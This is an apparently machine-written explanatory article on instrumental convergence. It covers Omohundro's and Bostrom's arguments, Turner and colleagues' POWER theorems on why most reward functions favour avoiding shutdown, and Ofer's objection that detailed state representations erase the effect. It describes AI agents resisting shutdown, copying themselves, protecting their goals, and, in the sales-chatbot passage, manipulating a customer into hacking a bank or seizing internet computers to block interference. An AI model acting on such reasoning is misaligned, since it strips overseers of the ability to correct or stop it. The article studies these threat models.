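# Do most goals favour keeping power in complex, richly described environments?

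## Goals, states and the claim that most goals favour keeping power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain means, such as staying operational or holding resources, help achieve a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The thesis has been most influential in the study of artificial intelligence, where researchers use it to argue that a capable system might resist correction or gather influence even though nobody designed it to.

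For about a decade, the claim that most goals favour keeping power rested on informal argument. Then, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it for simple mathematical models of decision-making. Roughly, the proof compares how many options each choice leaves open, and that number depends on how finely the model describes the world. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the result still holds when the world is described in much more detail and, if it does, what it would mean for real AI systems.

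### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Its designers gave it no wish to survive, but it can't play chess once it is turned off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. In a conference lecture on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he briefly described other drives he expected. Such a robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal. It would also try to keep its goal from being changed, just as an agent that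 loves books has reason to stop an arsonist from giving it the goal of burning them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that reaching them would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

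Bostrom's formulation combines a claim about what is useful with a prediction about what agents will do. Money helps with most projects, but whether a particular agent pursues it depends on whether the agent recognises this and on what else it would have to give up. Bostrom thought that greater intelligence would make an agent more likely to recognise such reasons, and he attached several conditions. The reason to survive applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. A software agent that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. Resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent that lacks the technology to use them or faces rivals of similar strength. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but this is not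 normally called a drive.

Shutdown became the standard test case partly because the argument that an agent would resist it is so short. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro needed only to observe that a chess player who cannot play while turned off should try not to be turned off. Shutdown also bears directly on safety. As Omohundro remarked in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), roboticists often tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine, but a machine of the kind he describes would try to prevent that. Shutdown is also easy to model because it is a single event, after which the agent has no further influence on anything.

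None of this settles how many goals favour staying on. Some do not, such as the goal of being off by midnight, which gives an agent every reason to cooperate with someone trying to switch it off. Turner and Riggs (2019), in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal companion to the proof, consider a sceptic who cites such a goal and concludes that talk of convergence is merely subjective. They reply that a few exceptions do not matter much if staying on is best for nearly all possible goals. Counting such goals requires defining exactly what a possible goal is and what choices the agent has.

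### States, rewards and optimal policies

Researchers usually take that account from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor.

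A game from Turner and Riggs is a simple example of a Markov decision process (MDP) with five states. The agent begins at Start, where it can move to Candy or Wait. From Wait it can move to Chocolate or Hug. Candy, Chocolate and Hug are terminal states, which the agent can never leave because every action there leads back to the same state. Each action in this game has one certain result, though an MDP may also include chance. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. For example, an agent at Wait has the same two moves however it got there.

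The reward function formally represents a goal by giving each state a number. Textbooks often attach rewards to transitions, but Turner and colleagues attach them to states, so a goal can depend only on what the states record. Suppose Candy has a reward of 0.7, Wait 0.1, Chocolate 0.9 and Hug 0.4, and that after leaving Start the agent collects the reward of its current state at every step. Chocolate is the best state to end up in, but to get there the agent must pass through Wait, which has a reward of only 0.1.

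Whether the detour pays depends on the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. With γ below 1, going to Candy is worth

0.7 + 0.7γ + 0.7γ² + … = 0.7/(1 − γ),

while waiting and then taking Chocolate is worth

0.1 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.1 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ).

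Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives 0.7 and 0.1 + 0.8γ, which are equal at γ = 0.75. An agent does best by taking the candy at once if its discount factor is below 0.75, and by waiting if it is above.

A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward possible under a given reward function and discount factor. "Optimal" describes only how well the policy does on that goal, not whether its behaviour is desirable.

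Turner and Riggs define "most goals" by letting the reward function vary at random. In the simplest version, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, for instance evenly between 0 and 1. This is the usual model of a randomly chosen goal. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters. Candy and Wait have equal chances of the higher reward, so waiting is best for half of all reward functions. When γ is close to 1, nearly all the reward comes from the final state. The agent gains nothing from waiting itself, but two of the three final states are reached through Wait, so waiting is best for two-thirds of reward functions.

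### Paths that meet and paths that do not

An MDP can be drawn as a state graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each transition. The graph's shape depends on what the modeller counts as a state.

In noughts and crosses, we can define a state as the current board. Suppose crosses takes the centre, noughts takes the top-left corner, and crosses takes the bottom-right corner. If crosses had taken its two squares in the opposite order, with the same reply in between, the board would be the same, and so would everything that can happen afterwards. The first three moves can be played in 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways, but they lead to only 252 different boards.

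If a state is instead the list of moves made so far, the rules and the play stay the same, but the 504 ways of making three moves lead to 504 different states. Paths that split never rejoin, because two lists that differ at one move still differ after more moves are added. A state graph like this is called a tree. It is an evenly branching tree if every state has the same number of distinct next states, as in an endless game with exactly two moves at each turn.

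Both descriptions of noughts and crosses are valid MDPs, because a state must contain enough to determine what can happen next but may contain more. The choice of which facts about the world belong to the state is called the state representation, and it affects which goals the model can express. If states are boards, every reward from the shared board onwards is the same whichever square crosses took first, so a goal that concerns only the final state cannot favour either order. If states are lists of moves, the two orders lead to different final states, so such a goal can favour one of them.

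### The switch-off example

The arithmetic of the candy game also applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent can either be switched off by its operators or stay on. If it is switched off, it enters a single final state, Off. If it stays on, it makes k further choices, each between two actions, and every sequence of choices leads to a different final state. Two choices give four final states, three give eight, and k choices give 2^k. Including Off, there are 2^k + 1 final states.

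Suppose that only the final state carries reward, and that each final state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. The agent knows the whole graph and plans perfectly. Its best choice is to be switched off if Off has the highest reward of the final states it can reach, and to stay on otherwise.

Since all the rewards come from the same distribution and none depends on another, each final state is equally likely to hold the highest. Off therefore holds it with probability 1/(2^k + 1), and the probability that staying on is best is

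2^k/(2^k + 1).

This fraction is 2/3 when k = 1, as in the candy game. It rises to 4/5 when k = 2 and to 1024/1025, or about 99.9 per cent, when k = 10.

The case k = 2 is small enough to check by hand. Any five different numbers can be assigned to the five final states in 120 ways. Off gets the highest number in 24 of these, and staying on is best in the other 96, which is 4/5 of the total. This calculation uses only the ranking of the numbers, so the shape of the distribution makes no difference.

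Off has exactly the same chance of being the best final state as any other, so the result does not mean that Off is a bad state. With k = 10, the agent would be just as unlikely to aim for any one of the other 1,024 endings if somebody named it in advance. Off differs from the others because it is the only ending on its side of the first fork, so the agent has to give up all the others at once to reach it.

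This result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. Suppose instead that all the endings that follow staying on share one reward and Off has another. The comparison is then between two draws, and staying on is best only half the time, however large k is. Extra endings strengthen the case for staying on only if the agent's goal gives them different rewards. Turner and Riggs do not expect the rewards in realistic tasks to be independent, and they offer the assumption as a starting point for theory.

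Turner and Riggs apply the same count to a grid of eleven squares adapted from a standard AI textbook. One square is a trap, and the agent can settle on any of the others. For an agent that gives enough weight to the future, entering the trap is best only if the trap has the highest reward, which happens with probability 1/11. They then let the trap represent shutdown and note that adding places to settle drives the probability towards zero. They conclude that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state.

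That conclusion applies well beyond the grid of eleven squares, but it explicitly requires the model to represent shutdown as a single terminal state. The switch-off example depends on the same condition, which is easy to overlook. As in every state of an MDP, an agent in Off still has actions available, but all of them lead back to Off. If it makes k two-way choices there, all 2^k possible sequences end in Off, which the model counts once. If the agent stays on instead, the 2^k sequences lead to 2^k different states, and the model counts every one. A more detailed state representation could separate outcomes that the plain example treats as the same, and at the extreme it could include a log of every action the agent has ever taken. The figure of 1024/1025 came from counting states, so it may not hold when the model describes those states in far more detail.

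## The theorems: why most goals avoid losing influence

The figure of 1024/1025 assumed independent rewards, but Turner and colleagues found a proof that does not need that assumption. It compares a smaller set of options with a larger one. Swapping some rewards turns each reward function whose best option is in the smaller set into a paired function whose best option is in the larger set. The proof works for any reward function, and in environments that involve chance, provided the state graph has the right kind of symmetry.

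### Describing options without mentioning goals

A proof about all goals at once needs a description of the agent's options that leaves goals out. Turner and colleagues use visit distributions. Suppose an agent starts in some state and follows a fixed policy. Its visit distribution is a list with one entry for each state, giving the expected number of visits to that state, where a visit after t steps counts as γ^t of a visit:

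f(γ) = e(s₀) + γ·e(s₁) + γ²·e(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent passes through, and e(s) is a list with 1 in the entry for s and 0 everywhere else. In an environment with chance, each term is an expected value. To find a policy's value under a given reward function, we multiply each entry of its visit distribution by that state's reward and add the results. The set of visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s), depends only on the environment, and the goal determines how much weight each entry gets.

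The paper's main illustration is a small graph with three regions. From Start, the agent can move straight to Off, a terminal state, or enter the left or right region. The left region has two states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 forever but can't stay at L2, so it can keep visiting L2 only by alternating between the two. The right region has the same layout, except that the agent can stay at either of its two states, R1 and R2.

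An agent that starts at Off has only one possible visit distribution, because it stays at Off. An agent that starts at L1 has two, because it can stay there or alternate between L1 and L2. If γ is 1/2, staying gives 2 discounted visits to L1, while alternating gives 4/3 to L1 and 2/3 to L2. An agent that starts at R1 has three, because it can stay there, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and stay there.

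One of those three, alternating between R1 and R2, makes no difference because it can never beat both staying at R1 and settling at R2. No reward function makes it the only best option, so Turner and colleagues call it dominated and leave it out of the comparison. Alternating between L1 and L2 is not dominated, because an agent with a high reward at L2 has no better way to keep collecting it. The theorems therefore depend on the number of options that could be uniquely best for some goal, which may be far smaller than the number of policies.

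### POWER in the three-region graph

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, a view they borrow from philosophy. Their measure, POWER, averages over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from s under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and has no control over that first reward. The total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front converts it to an average reward per step.

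Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent at Off collects Off's reward forever, so the POWER of Off is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An agent at R1 can settle at whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so the POWER of R1 is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3. The POWER of L1 is between these values, because when L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

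| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Off | stay | 1/2 |
| L1 | stay, or alternate with L2 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), close to 7/12 when γ is close to 1 |
| R1 | stay, settle at R2, or alternate with R2 | 2/3 |

The same calculation applies to the switch-off example. When γ is close to 1, the POWER of staying on is the average value of the highest of 2^k draws, 2^k/(2^k + 1). With k = 10 that is 1024/1025, compared with 1/2 for Off. The gains shrink quickly as k grows, and going from 512 endings to 1,024 adds less than a thousandth.

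No state can have more POWER than the average of the highest reward anywhere in the graph. A state reaches that limit if the agent can get from it to every other state in one step and stay wherever it likes. If two states can each reach the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. A far-sighted agent therefore loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can immediately undo. Large losses come from steps it can't undo, such as entering Off.

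Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, depends in simple cases on how many states the agent can reach in n steps. Someone has to choose n, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even. POWER avoids this problem by using the agent's own discount factor instead of n.

### Orbits and the swapping proof

POWER still depends on D. If D contains only the goal of being at Off, Off has the highest POWER in the graph. So to claim that Off has less power than R1, we need a way to count across distributions.

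Turner and colleagues count reward functions within orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that result from swapping its rewards among states. For example, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) simplify the video game Pac-Man to three endings: being killed by a nearby ghost, eating a cherry, or eating an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, which make up one orbit. Death has the highest value in two of the six, and one of the fruits does in the other four.

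A statement holds for "most" goals, in the paper's sense, if at least as many members of every orbit strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, whose orbits come from the same exchanges of states. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, exchanging states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member and the result holds for it outright.

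The proof compares two sets of options, A and B, where B contains a copy of A, meaning that some exchange of states, φ, turns every option in A into an option in B. The exchange must swap states in pairs and leave the rest alone, so applying it twice restores the original. In the three-region graph, φ swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, along with the states through which the agent enters each region, so it turns "stay at L1" into "stay at R1".

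Write A(R) for the value of the best option in A under reward function R, φA for the copy of A inside B, and φR for the reward function after the exchange. Now suppose that A is better than B under R. Then

A(φR) = φA(R) ≤ B(R) < A(R) = φA(φR) ≤ B(φR).

The two equalities hold because exchanging the options and the rewards together only relabels the states. Both "≤" steps hold because φA lies inside B, so the best option in B is at least as good as the best one in φA. The strict inequality in the middle is our assumption. Together, these steps show that B is better than A under φR. Since φ maps different reward functions to different ones, each member of the orbit that favours A has its own partner that favours B, so no more members favour A than favour B.

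For example, take a reward function that gives 1 to L1 and L2 and 0 to every other state. Being at L1 is then worth 1/(1 − γ) and being at R1 is worth 0. After the exchange, R1 and R2 have the rewards, so the two values swap.

The pairing does not work in the other direction, because the right region has an option that the left lacks. Suppose R2 has a reward of 1, L2 has 0.8 and every other state has 0. A far-sighted agent averages 1 per step on the right and 0.4 on the left. Exchanging the rewards of R2 and L2 still leaves the right better, because settling at R2 earns 0.8 per step while alternating on the left averages 0.5.

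### Three results and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 applies this argument to a choice between two actions, a and a′, in a state s. Write F(s | a) for the visit distributions of policies that take a in s. Suppose that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). Then, for every discount factor from 0 to 1:

- the POWER that the agent can expect after a is at least as high as after a′ for most distributions, POWER(after a) ≥most POWER(after a′), provided that the agent can't return to s after taking a′;
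- a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal, P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), provided that the only ways from s into the states that follow a or a′ are those two actions or actions with identical effects.

The proviso on optimality is needed because an optimal action has to beat every alternative. If a third action also led into the left region, swapping the rewards of left and right would change that action's value too, and the pairing could fail. The three-region graph meets all the conditions, so going right is optimal for more goals than going left, whatever the discount factor.

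In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner gave an everyday example. Before going shopping, you can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to say that you hate them. After asking, you can do everything you could have done after the insult, and you can also get a lift. Turner called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement", because the smaller part of the graph must exactly match a piece of the larger part.

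Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply because it ignores everything that happens along the way. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. For such an agent an option is simply a list of the share of its time that it eventually spends in each state, called a recurrent state distribution (RSD). Staying at R1 for ever is one RSD, and splitting the time equally between L1 and L2 is another. Let D and D′ now be two sets of RSDs that the agent can bring about from s. If D contains a copy of D′, and no other RSD that could be uniquely best involves any of the states in D or D′, then

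P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average),

where P(D, average) is the probability that some RSD in D gives the highest average reward. The routes to the two sets need not resemble each other at all.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x in which the agent can stay for ever. If the agent can also be certain of reaching at least one other state of this kind, then

P(every RSD except staying at x, average) ≥most P(staying at x, average).

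If there are at least two others, the reverse statement fails, so there is a real tendency against ending up at x, not just a tie.

This corollary concerns only where agents end up. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that could idle for ever in the middle of a room. For most goals the robot does not end up idling on that spot, but it may still cross it on the way to somewhere else. An agent can't pass through shutdown, however, when the model represents it as a terminal state. If it is best for the agent to end up anywhere else, it must never enter shutdown. Together with the corollary, this proves that most goals favour avoiding shutdown in any such model that offers somewhere else to stay.

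### Pac-Man without the score

Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man to show that the argument assumes little about the agent's goal. The player steers a character through a maze while avoiding ghosts. They keep the rules of the game but drop the score and allow any reward function. In their example, a ghost is just to the left, so going left leads straight to a "game over" state that displays the final layout of the board. Going the other way keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes within reach, including later levels and the many other ways a game can end.

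By Corollary 6.14, most reward functions make it best not to go left. Most of these reward functions have nothing in common with the original score, and the agent gets no reward for survival itself. A reward function that favours dying to this ghost has a partner that favours, for example, dying on level 53, which requires the agent to survive the first 52 levels.

The example also depends on how the model describes death. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen, showing only the words "game over". Turner replied that an agent maximising its average reward would then have no general tendency to stay alive, because every game ends in the same state and its length makes no difference to the long-run average. Filan thought this a poor model of how intelligent agents would behave. Turner agreed and suggested looking instead at agents with a discount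 factor slightly below 1, which still care a little about what happens before the end. The result changes with the states in the model, even though the ghost kills the character in both versions.

### From at least half to at least three quarters

Showing that one side can't lose the vote guarantees only that, ties aside, at least half of each orbit favours that side, however many options it contains. This is a weak guarantee. Turner and colleagues wondered whether an environment with a million suitable exchanges would create a stronger tendency than one with a single exchange.

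Turner and Tadepalli proved a theorem that compares how many members of an orbit favour set A with how many favour set B. Suppose that for each member that favours A, n exchanges each produce a member that favours B, and that no two of the resulting members are the same. Then at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. Leaving out ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit favours B. The theorem applies beyond optimal policies to decision-makers they call retargetable, whose choices change when somebody changes a parameter.

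In the three-region graph, an agent at Start maximises its average reward. If Off is strictly the best place to end up, we can swap its reward with that of L1, R1 or R2. Each swap makes staying on better than Off. The three resulting reward functions differ because each puts the highest of these four rewards in a different state. So n is 3, and at least three quarters of every orbit favours avoiding Off.

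If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a direct calculation shows that Off is best for 113/480 of reward functions, or about 24 per cent. The left region is best for about 29 per cent and the right for about 47 per cent. Avoiding Off is therefore best for about 76 per cent, slightly more than three quarters, because the agent can also beat Off by alternating between L1 and L2.

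In the switch-off example, 2^k endings can trade rewards with Off, so the bound is 2^k/(2^k + 1), the same fraction that independent rewards gave. This result is much stronger because each orbit has to meet the bound separately. Turner (2022) summarised the pattern in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

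### When gaining power is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies do not always tend to move towards states with more POWER. In their counterexample, the agent has two possible first moves. One leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, when γ is close to 1 and rewards are independent and uniform. Yet they calculate that the move towards more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

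On AXRP, Turner used the example of a teleporter to explain why a move that increases power may not be optimal for most goals. The teleporter can take you anywhere on Earth except one place, and you could spend an extra step upgrading it to reach that place too. The upgrade increases your power, because POWER depends on the average value of what an agent could achieve, and one more option always helps a little. But whether a move is optimal for most goals depends on how many goals have a use for it, and for almost every destination it is better to leave at once.

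The two measures agree at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. There, the action with more outcomes leads to more POWER and is best on average for most goals. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common wherever actions are irreversible. Shutdown is the clearest case, because an agent that has been off for one step can't reverse that choice. An agent that could upgrade its abilities at any time is closer to the teleporter case, and may have little reason to do so early.

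### What the theorems assume and what remains a conjecture

The environments in the original proofs have a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. In most real tasks, the agent doesn't always know this. The agents also follow optimal policies, which trained systems rarely do in complex environments. Turner and colleagues mention these limitations and expect the main conclusions to carry over.

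The theorems allow for chance, but if it affects different parts of the environment in slightly different ways, one part may no longer contain the exact copy of another that the theorems require. Turner said on AXRP that he suspects changing a probability by 0.0001 should weaken the conclusion only slightly, but the original theorems do not cover approximate copies. A similar gap remains when the discount factor, γ, is just below 1. Because POWER changes smoothly with γ, an action that strictly gains POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is sufficiently close to 1. The paper leaves open whether the tendencies in Theorem 6.13, which concern what is optimal, also carry over.

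POWER can give odd results for agents with limited knowledge. One policy open to you is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has an astronomically large number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to a third ending, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. The second state has more POWER because it has three endings, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly find only one of them, so the first state is more useful to it. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER that averages over the policies the agent can find, and it rises as the agent learns.

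The theorems count every member of an orbit equally when they say "most", but people who build agents do not choose goals that way. As the previous section showed, staying on is best only half the time when all the endings that follow it share one reward. This does not contradict the theorems. With five final states, a goal that gives 1 to Off and 0 to the other four has an orbit of five members if only final states carry reward, and four of them favour staying on. But each of those four rewards only one of the endings that follow staying on, and a designer who treats those endings alike would never choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others and that designers try to specify good goals, but they say that finding the members that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard.

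Within these limits, the tendency to avoid shutdown is proven. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. They write that they do not yet understand formally when, or why, gaining POWER takes power away from others. Their shutdown proof needs only a terminal state and other places where the agent can stay. A proof about resources would have to show that a rich agent's options contain a copy of a poor agent's, in an environment where other agents respond to the agent's actions.

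On AXRP, Turner described early work on this question. He and a student, Jacob Stavrianos, studied games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. They defined each player's power given how the others play, and found that the players' total power is at least that constant. For example, two poor chess players can both have the power to win, because each could beat the other by playing perfectly. The total equals the constant only when no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and in that case one player can gain power only if another loses it. Turner said he did not yet have a formal account of situations in which everyone can gain, such as when someone invents a tool and sells it to other people.

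In the same interview, Turner said that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk, because it deals with optimal policies in fully observed environments. In his thesis, he went much further than the proofs, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world.

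## The objection: if every action is recorded, no choice keeps more power

Under the theorems, one choice has an advantage over another when its options include a copy of the other's, plus something extra. If each set of options contains a copy of the other, neither choice has an advantage. In 2021, a forum commenter who writes as Ofer argued that describing the world in enough detail can produce this balance, so that the difference between choices disappears by Turner and colleagues' own measure. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that more complex environments create stronger incentives to seek power.

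### The unread blog

Ofer made the argument while commenting on a draft report about existential risk from power-seeking AI, which referred readers to Turner's work for a formal definition of power. He doubted that POWER matched the ordinary meaning of "power". The example under discussion was a student choosing between going straight to college and taking a gap year. The gap year leads to more POWER, because the student can still go to college afterwards. But Ofer observed that people do not normally become less powerful when they pay their tuition fees, even though they have given up the option of not paying.

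Ofer then added a blog to the example. The student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller counts its contents as part of the state. The blog has no effect on the student's prospects, but a student who worked in a shop and then travelled is now in a different state from one who travelled first, even if everything else is the same. Since paths that used to meet no longer do, Ofer concluded that the state graph becomes an evenly branching tree, in which all states have equal POWER. Turner quoted the passage in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021) as an example of the complaint that his results depend on subjective modelling choices.

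A tree that records every past action can still branch unevenly. If we describe noughts and crosses by the list of moves so far, the state graph is a tree, but some games end after five moves and others last for nine, so some moves leave more possible games open than others. If the players had to fill all nine squares even after someone had won, every opening move would lead to the same number of complete lists, 8! = 40,320. Ofer's argument likewise works only if the student has the same number of actions at each step, whatever has happened before, and the blog records all of them.

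### Why every branch has the same POWER

Suppose the environment is a finite tree. Each state except the final ones has b next states, and each action leads with certainty to one of them. An agent that reaches a final state stays there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Write W(h) for the value of the best policy from a state with h choices still ahead, including that state's own reward, R. In a final state the agent collects R at every step, so

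W(0) = R/(1 − γ).

With choices remaining, the agent collects R once and then moves to the best of the b next states:

W(h) = R + γ × the highest of b independent copies of W(h − 1).

The copies are independent because no two branches share a state. They have the same distribution because the branches have the same shape and all the rewards come from the same source. POWER leaves out R and multiplies the rest by (1 − γ)/γ, which gives

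POWER = (1 − γ) × E[the highest of b independent copies of W(h − 1)].

Apart from the reward distribution, POWER depends only on b, γ and h, so two states with the same number of choices ahead have the same POWER. Every action uses up one choice, and therefore all the actions available at a given state lead to states with equal POWER.

POWER still changes over time in a finite tree. With two actions at each step, rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and γ close to 1, it is 8/9 with three choices ahead, 4/5 with two, 2/3 with one and 1/2 with none. The agent loses POWER as it uses up its choices, but it loses the same amount whichever action it takes. Ofer describes all states as equal in his shorter statements of the argument, but in an earlier, more exact comment he claims this only for states the agent can reach at the same time step.

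In an infinite tree, the qualification is unnecessary because the agent always has infinitely many choices ahead, so every state has the same POWER. The formula for POWER still works if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, but the theorems do not strictly apply, because Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states. Theorem 6.13 also compares the long-run share of time an agent spends in each state, and in an infinite tree these shares are all zero because the agent never visits a state twice. When Turner raised the problem of infinite state spaces, Ofer replied that his argument only needs a finite tree whose last states lead back to themselves.

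Ofer's argument assumed independent rewards, but the tie also holds under Turner and colleagues' way of counting "most goals". In a finite, evenly branching tree, we can pair each state that follows an action a with the state the agent would reach by taking another action a′ and then making the same later choices. Swapping the rewards within every pair turns a goal that favours a into one that favours a′, and vice versa. Each set of options contains a copy of the other, so Proposition 6.9 applies in both directions, and in every orbit exactly as many reward functions favour a as favour a′.

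### The switch-off example with a log

In the plain switch-off example, k two-way choices lead to 2^k possible final states if the agent stays on, but only one if it is off. Suppose the agent makes each choice by pressing a left or a right button, and keeps pressing them after shutdown. The buttons no longer do anything, but a log records every press, and the modeller includes the log in the state.

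With k = 2, the single state Off becomes four: off with the log left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. In general there are now 2^k final states on each side of the first fork. If their rewards are independent, the probability that staying on is best is

2^k/(2^k + 2^k) = 1/2.

With k = 10 the probability was 1024/1025 without the log. With the log it is 1024/2048, and adding more choices makes no difference.

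When γ is close to 1, the log raises the POWER of being off from 1/2 to 1024/1025. Staying on has that same POWER with or without the log. By this measure, an agent that can only add entries to an idle log has as much power as one that is still running.

The log has to continue to the end to produce an exact tie. If it records only the first j presses after shutdown, there are 2^j final states on the off side, and staying on is best with probability 2^k/(2^k + 2^j). For k = 10 this gives:

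| Presses recorded after shutdown | Final states when off | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1024/1025, about 99.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 32/33, about 97% |
| 8 | 256 | 4/5 |
| 9 | 512 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

If the log misses only the last press, staying on is still best for twice as many goals as being off. The original result holds in full if the log stops at shutdown, however detailed the record was up to that point.

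Ofer accepted this limit. He agreed that in some environments an agent can lose its ability to influence what happens, and that POWER there should generally be higher when the agent keeps that ability. The state graph of such an environment is never an evenly branching tree, so his argument does not apply. He thought many real-world problems, but not all, are of this kind, and that whether a problem qualifies can depend on how its states and actions are defined.

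### A sales chatbot and a list of atoms

The chatbot case appears in the comments under *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. A company trains a chatbot to sell things, and each training episode is a conversation with one customer. The state is all the text the two have written so far. Ofer asked whether this includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, the customer's departure doesn't reduce the number of different texts the chatbot can still produce, and POWER is the same whatever it writes. If the conversation instead ends when the customer leaves, a message that drives the customer away cuts off all the longer conversations.

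But a customer's replies involve chance, which can break the tie. Suppose one message leads to a state where the chatbot can choose between two certain endings. Another leads to a state where it chooses between two coin flips, each between two different endings. A complete record of the conversation keeps all six endings separate. If the endings' rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first state has a POWER of 2/3 and the second a POWER of 37/60, or about 0.62. Each coin flip averages a good ending with a worse one, so the chatbot is less able to secure a high reward. Ofer's equality holds if the customer's replies are predictable, or if chance works the same way after every message.

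Turner thought the unread blog was a strange thing to include in a model. Ofer answered with a world much like Earth, in which a state is a list of coordinates that gives the position of every atom. The world follows the laws of physics, except that at each step the agent chooses a string of text, which appears somewhere in the world as if by magic. Ofer added this exception to avoid a difficulty about agents that are part of their own environment. If a computer inside the world ran the agent, somebody could turn the computer off, and it would then be unclear what the agent's actions were.

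Even without an added log, two different sequences of strings can never lead to the same state if each string leaves some trace in the arrangement of the atoms that no later event erases. If the agent can also choose from the same number of strings at every step, the state graph is again an evenly branching tree. Ofer thought that complexity alone could have this effect, without any peculiar modelling decision. A modeller who tried to leave nothing out would then find that no action led to more POWER than any other.

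Yet the usual argument for expecting an agent to seek power, that control over resources helps it achieve its goal, seems to apply in this world. Ofer imagined an agent that does the work of a human salesperson and whose reward is the money the customer pays over a long period. If some string would lead the customer to start a process that takes over most of the computers on the internet and prevents people from interfering, an optimal policy would have to use that string or another that earned at least as much.

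In another version, the agent gets the customer to run a program that hacks a bank, and trillions of dollars in payments appear to reach the company. Then someone at the bank notices and shuts down the compromised system. The agent can still choose any string at the next step, and every choice leads to a new state, so its POWER is no lower than if nobody had noticed. But its scheme has failed, and it had good reason to stop the bank from noticing. POWER measures how many different futures the agent can bring about, but not whether those futures differ in ways that matter to its goal.

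### When the present state reveals the whole past

The blog and the atoms both meet Ofer's general condition, which is that an observer could work out the agent's complete history of actions from any state the agent can reach. An environment that meets this condition in effect contains an action log, even if nobody put one there. For example, a security camera in a robot's room could serve as the log if its recording is part of the state and shows everything the robot does.

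If every state records the actions that led to it, two paths in the graph can never meet, because the state where they met would be compatible with two different histories. The graph must therefore be a tree. Ofer also assumes that the agent always has the same set of actions, so every state has the same number of branches.

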